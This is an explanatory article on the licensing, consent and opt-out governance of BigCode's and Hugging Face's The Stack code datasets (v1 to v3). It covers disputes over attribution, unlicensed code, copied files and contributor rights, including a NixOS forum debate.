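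A better defence of the licence filter does not rely on consent. A permissive licence is meant to allow uses that the developer did not foresee, and a developer who wanted to approve each new use would have had little reason to choose one. On this view, BigCode had permission even if the developer never imagined a code model. That permission is conditional, though, usually on preserving the developer's copyright notice.

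Lawyers and programmers disagreed about whether licence conditions apply to training. Kocetkov and colleagues cite Matthew Butterick, who argued that models are derivative works of their training material and must comply even with permissive licences. Others thought that developers of code models could probably rely on copyright exceptions, such as fair use in the United States, and so would not need a licence to train on the code.

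BigCode kept code under the MIT licence, which requires anyone who copies the software, or a substantial part of it, to include its copyright and permission notice. Hughes and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that the project "chose to only keep licenses without an attribution clause", a choice they explain by noting that a model cannot reliably credit the sources of its output. MIT is the first entry in the list of licences for v1.1 and was by far the most common licence in the download, covering 13.2 million repositories, more than half of those with a detected licence.

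The statement is inaccurate even if it was meant to exclude only licences that demand a visible credit, beyond a notice kept with the source code. The list also includes CC-BY-4.0, a Creative Commons licence whose main condition is credit to the author, and a licence named BSD-3-Clause-Attribution. BigCode records no change of licences in v1.2, the version used for StarCoder. Elsewhere in the same governance card, Hughes and colleagues tell users of The Stack to comply with attribution clauses where they apply.

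Applying the rule as written would have removed most of the dataset. The Unlicense and CC0, the two most common licences in the download that require no notice, together cover fewer than 0.7 million repositories. BigCode kept the MIT code and made its users responsible for including the notices. If StarCoder reproduces a long passage from an MIT project, a programmer who publishes it may have to include the original notice, and has to run BigCode's search tool to find out.

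## How well has the opt-out worked since 2022?

According to Hughes and colleagues, BigCode opened its search page and its first formal opt-out process on 15 November 2022. That day was also the cut-off for v1.1 of The Stack, so the first batch of removals covered only people who had objected by then. BigCode sent a reminder in December and closed the next batch on 9 February 2023. By the time BigCode processed StarCoder's training data, 44 people had opted out, according to The Turing Way, an online handbook on research practice.

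That is very few for a dataset drawn from millions of repositories, but it is weak evidence of approval. Anyone who opted out had to hear of BigCode, look up their username and file a request within a few months. Objections also continued, and in *Opt-out form*, a discussion on the dataset's Hugging Face page, a commenter later counted more than 1,700 requests on GitHub. One person can file several requests, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

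### What objectors want

BigCode's interviews and workshops with 50 people in early 2023 suggested little opposition, since nobody interviewed wanted to opt out. But some people who did opt out want a system based on opt-in consent. *What Makes Code Generation Ethically Sourced?* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 practitioners, most of them researchers. Xu and colleagues emailed 50 people who had asked BigCode to remove their repositories, and six replied. Asked to define an ethically sourced code model in their own words, three of the six called for opt-in consent. One wanted models to learn only from code "voluntarily offered up by developers", and ruled out even MIT-licensed projects published before language models became common. The invitation began by reminding these six of their opt-out requests, which may have prompted them to think about consent.

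Neither sample can tell us how many developers object. Suppose BigCode had picked 50 developers at random and none had wanted to leave. The true share of objectors could still be almost 6%, because a sample of 50 would miss a group of that size about one time in twenty:

$$(1-0.058)^{50}\approx 0.05$$

For three people out of six, a similar calculation gives a range of roughly 12% to 88%. That range assumes the six were typical of everyone who opted out, but BigCode's participants were not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that people interested in the topic were more likely to answer.

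The two results are compatible, since most developers could be comfortable with an opt-out while the few who use it reject the whole idea. Small samples are better for finding problems than for measuring how common they are. One of the six, for example, praised OLMo 2, an open language model, because its developers do not use "data without consent". This person had opted out of The Stack but apparently did not know that OLMo 2's developers had relied on it, as Xu and colleagues point out.

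Users in the Hugging Face discussion had the same disagreement over the default. ghisvail argued that BigCode should have asked first, and wanted a file, like robots.txt for web crawlers, for telling every model developer to stay away. clem replied that The Stack was a practical middle ground, more open than most companies' secret scraping, and offered to help anyone willing to lead an opt-in dataset.

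Xu and colleagues concede that asking first would be difficult because many repository owners leave no contact details. An opt-in dataset would leave out everyone who had never heard of it, including people who would have said yes. It would probably be much smaller, but it would not count silence as agreement.

### Code without a licence

For The Stack v2, the 2024 dataset behind StarCoder2, BigCode relied more heavily on treating developers' silence as consent. It took the files from Software Heritage, an archive of public source code, instead of downloading them from GitHub. Along with permissively licensed files, it included files for which its tools had detected no licence, which v1 had excluded.

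The change gave BigCode access to far more code. More than four in five repositories in its original download had no detectable licence, and BigCode had found in a 2022 test that leaving them out lowered a model's score. The full dataset grew from 6.4 to 67.5 terabytes, although a different source and a later cut-off also contributed. BigCode relied on the opt-out to protect owners who objected.

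When no licence is detected, the tools may have missed one, but often the owner never chose one. Copyright law then defaults to "all rights reserved", as Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) note in *Cracks in The Stack*. For v1, BigCode could at least argue that developers had chosen terms allowing broad reuse, but it could not argue this for people who had posted code without any terms. In *Legal issue(s)*, a report on the dataset's Hugging Face page, a user objected that having an opt-out "is not a defense of copyright infringement".

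Fair use might still make the training legal, but it would not show that the owners of unlicensed code had consented. BigCode had meant v1's filter to respect developers' wishes as well as their legal rights.

Jahanshahi and Mockus also tested whether BigCode's licence labels were correct for files that programmers had copied from one project to another. Git, the version-control system that GitHub is built around, computes a fingerprint from each file's contents, so identical copies have the same one. The researchers took 582.9 million files from a filtered training version of v2 and looked up their fingerprints in World of Code, an index of nearly all public repositories and their histories. When a file appeared in several projects, they treated the project with the earliest commit as its origin and compared the licences. They found that:

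- 90.3 million files, or 15.5%, appeared in more than one project.
- For 60.9 million of those, the apparent origin was a different project from the one BigCode had recorded.
- In 22.5 million of these cases, the licence of the apparent origin also differed from BigCode's label.
- 1,868,500 files that BigCode had labelled as unlicensed, and 1,024,095 that it had labelled as permissive, came from projects with restrictive licences.

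The last two numbers give the share of files that came from restrictively licensed projects:

$$\frac{1{,}868{,}500+1{,}024{,}095}{582{,}933{,}549}=\frac{2{,}892{,}595}{582{,}933{,}549}\approx 0.5\%$$

In a smaller, more heavily filtered version of the dataset, the share was about 0.3%.

The real figure could be higher or lower than 0.5%. The estimate assumes that the earliest public commit marks a file's true origin, which is wrong if the code began somewhere private or in a project missing from World of Code. It also assumes that a project's licence covers every file in it, but some files have their own terms. An author may have released the same file under two licences, in which case the permissive copy is legitimate. The method also misses edited copies, because changing a single character gives a file a new fingerprint.

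Another 10.3 million files had a permissive label but seem to have come from projects with no licence. Including them would raise the share to about 2.3%. BigCode deliberately accepted unlicensed code in v2, so these files did not break its rule. But a user who kept only the files labelled permissive would still get them.

### Did BigCode act on the requests?

The commenter who counted 1,700 requests also thought that BigCode had not dealt with even the earliest ones, because "the code is still there". The comment links to the public list of requests but does not name a repository or a version of the dataset, so the claim is hard to check.

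There is good evidence that BigCode processed early requests. It removed a first batch before releasing v1.1 and a second for v1.2. The change history of BigCode's *the-stack-metadata* (2023), a companion dataset describing the repositories, includes an entry from 13 March 2023 for removing "opt out repos" from v1.2.

The status of a GitHub request does not prove whether BigCode removed the code, because closing a request and deleting files from the dataset are separate jobs. Someone may delete the files and leave the request open, or close the request without deleting them. The only way to check is to look for the repository in the newest version of the dataset, and even then an identical file may be there because someone else copied it.

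The long gap between versions is a stronger complaint. BigCode planned an update every three months but warned that the schedule might change. Its *Datasets* page lists nothing after v1.2, which came out in March 2023. A mirror of Hugging Face's dataset card lists a v1.3 that removed repositories whose owners had opted out before 29 July 2026. The official card for the near-deduplicated version still ended at v1.2 on 25 July, but that was before the v1.3 cut-off, so it isn't evidence for or against the removal.

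If v1.3 is genuine, a developer who asked in the spring of 2023 for their code to be removed waited more than three years for BigCode's first dataset to drop it; otherwise, they may still be waiting. The mirror's entry also mentions removing repositories whose owners no longer have GitHub accounts. That would help people who can't use the normal process because they have deleted the account they would need to prove ownership.

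BigCode did apply later requests to The Stack v2. In *Legal issue(s)*, another report on Hugging Face, a developer called arborelia wrote that, according to the search page, BigCode had removed their repositories from v2.1. But Hugging Face was still distributing v2.0.1, which contained them, and BigCode had trained StarCoder2 on that older version. Arborelia also complained that BigCode had not applied the previous year's requests to v2.0, and believed that these made up most of the requests.

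So arborelia's request had worked as BigCode designed it, and their code was still available to download. Keeping an old version online helps researchers repeat experiments but leaves removed code available, a conflict that BigScience's data governance group had foreseen. It also lets users easily ignore the rule requiring them to switch to the latest version. The only reply came from a user who was training models on the dataset and promised to leave out arborelia's repository.

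### What changed in The Stack v3

A code research team at Hugging Face, rather than BigCode, released the next full version in July 2026. The team included Anton Lozhkov, first author on BigCode's StarCoder2 paper. *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, an article by the online education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the team credits BigCode's earlier work on data filters, personal-information detection and governance.

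| | The Stack v1 | The Stack v2 | The Stack v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released by | BigCode, 2022 | BigCode, 2024 | Hugging Face, 2026 |
| Source of the files | BigCode's download of GitHub | Software Heritage | Hugging Face's download of GitHub |
| Size of the full dataset | 6.4 terabytes | 67.5 terabytes | 113.7 terabytes |
| Code with no detected licence | Excluded | Included | Included |
| What users download | The files | Identifiers for fetching the files | The files |
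| Opt-out | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Hugging Face kept the opt-out. Developers still use "Am I in The Stack" to check whether their code is included, and if they object, Hugging Face removes it in a later patch release.

The team also still filters files by licence. ScanCode reads files with names such as LICENSE or COPYING, and the team applies any licence it finds to everything in that folder and its subfolders. The team drops files with a non-permissive licence and keeps those with none. This method probably still has the weakness that Jahanshahi and Mockus measured, because a GPL file copied into an MIT project without its licence text would be labelled MIT.

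The team offers both a training set and the full corpus. The training set has 15.9 terabytes of code from 173 million repositories. The team removed near-duplicates from it and put placeholders where a detection model found names, passwords, keys, email addresses or IP addresses. The full corpus covers 224 million repositories, without these redactions. Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, the card for that corpus, warns that the files may contain credentials and other personal data, and leaves users to clean what they take.

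Like the unredacted corpus, BigCode's v1 dataset may contain passwords, because its Hugging Face card still describes the removal of personal information as a work in progress. The new corpus exposes more material. It reflects GitHub as it stood on 7 August 2025, so a password that a developer published that summer and deleted in the autumn may still be in it.

A change in the terms matters more for the opt-out. Users of v1 had to keep their copies up to date and pass that duty on. Hugging Face released v3 under ODC-By, an open database licence whose main condition is credit to the source. Users must still respect the licences of the original code, but neither ODC-By nor the card for the full corpus requires them to update their copies. Someone who downloaded v3 before a developer opted out can apparently keep using the old copy without breaking the dataset's licence.

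The duty to update was hard to enforce, so losing it may change little in practice, though it did give conscientious companies a reason to replace their data. The new format also creates more copies of the code. With v2, users downloaded a list of identifiers and then fetched the files from the archive, whereas every download of v3 includes the code itself.

### Copies and co-authors

Even if everyone updated promptly, the opt-out would still miss code that other people had copied. Jahanshahi and Mockus traced 60.9 million files, about a tenth of the dataset they studied, to a different project. For those files, the owner according to BigCode's records is probably not the person who first published the code.

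Removing duplicates does not solve this. When several repositories contain nearly the same file, the training set for v3 keeps the version from the repository with the most stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes). If a popular project copies a little-known developer's file, the developer may therefore have no control over the version that ends up in the training data.

People who contribute to a repository they do not own have a different problem. Hugging Face's card for v1 calls for "proof of code contribution" from anyone who wants code removed, which suggests that contributors could apply. But under BigCode's own instructions, people can request removal only for repositories they own.

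A dispute over this broke out in July 2026 among volunteers for NixOS, a Linux-based operating system. In *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, a thread on the project's forum, a contributor complained that The Stack included all of NixOS's repositories. They did not consent to the use of their own contributions but had no authority to opt out on the organisation's behalf, so they asked someone with that authority to file a request.

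Other volunteers disagreed. One asked why anyone who objected to this would contribute to a project under the MIT licence, which permits use "without restriction". The contributor replied that the licence also requires people to keep the copyright notice, and that training separates the code from that notice. Another participant quoted a US court ruling, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which described training language models on copyrighted works as "quintessentially transformative", a point in favour of fair use. Someone else doubted that leaving would achieve much, since companies had probably trained on the code already.

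One volunteer was happy for models to learn from their work, because this would make the models better at helping people use NixOS. The volunteer offered to put the question on the NixOS steering committee's agenda. Any decision by the committee would apply to every contributor, so opting out would remove the work of people who want to be included, and staying in would override the contributor who had complained.

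Forks, which are copies of a repository under another account, complicate even a collective decision. A participant asked whether each fork counts as a separate repository, and nobody answered. Hugging Face left out forks with fewer than five stars, but the others have their own entries in the full corpus, so a request from NixOS might not cover a popular fork of its code.

Letting each contributor withdraw their own lines would respect individual wishes better, but it could leave programs with pieces missing. It would also require a record of who wrote what. The Stack v3 has one snapshot of each repository, without the history of changes, so Hugging Face would have to go back to GitHub to find which lines to remove.
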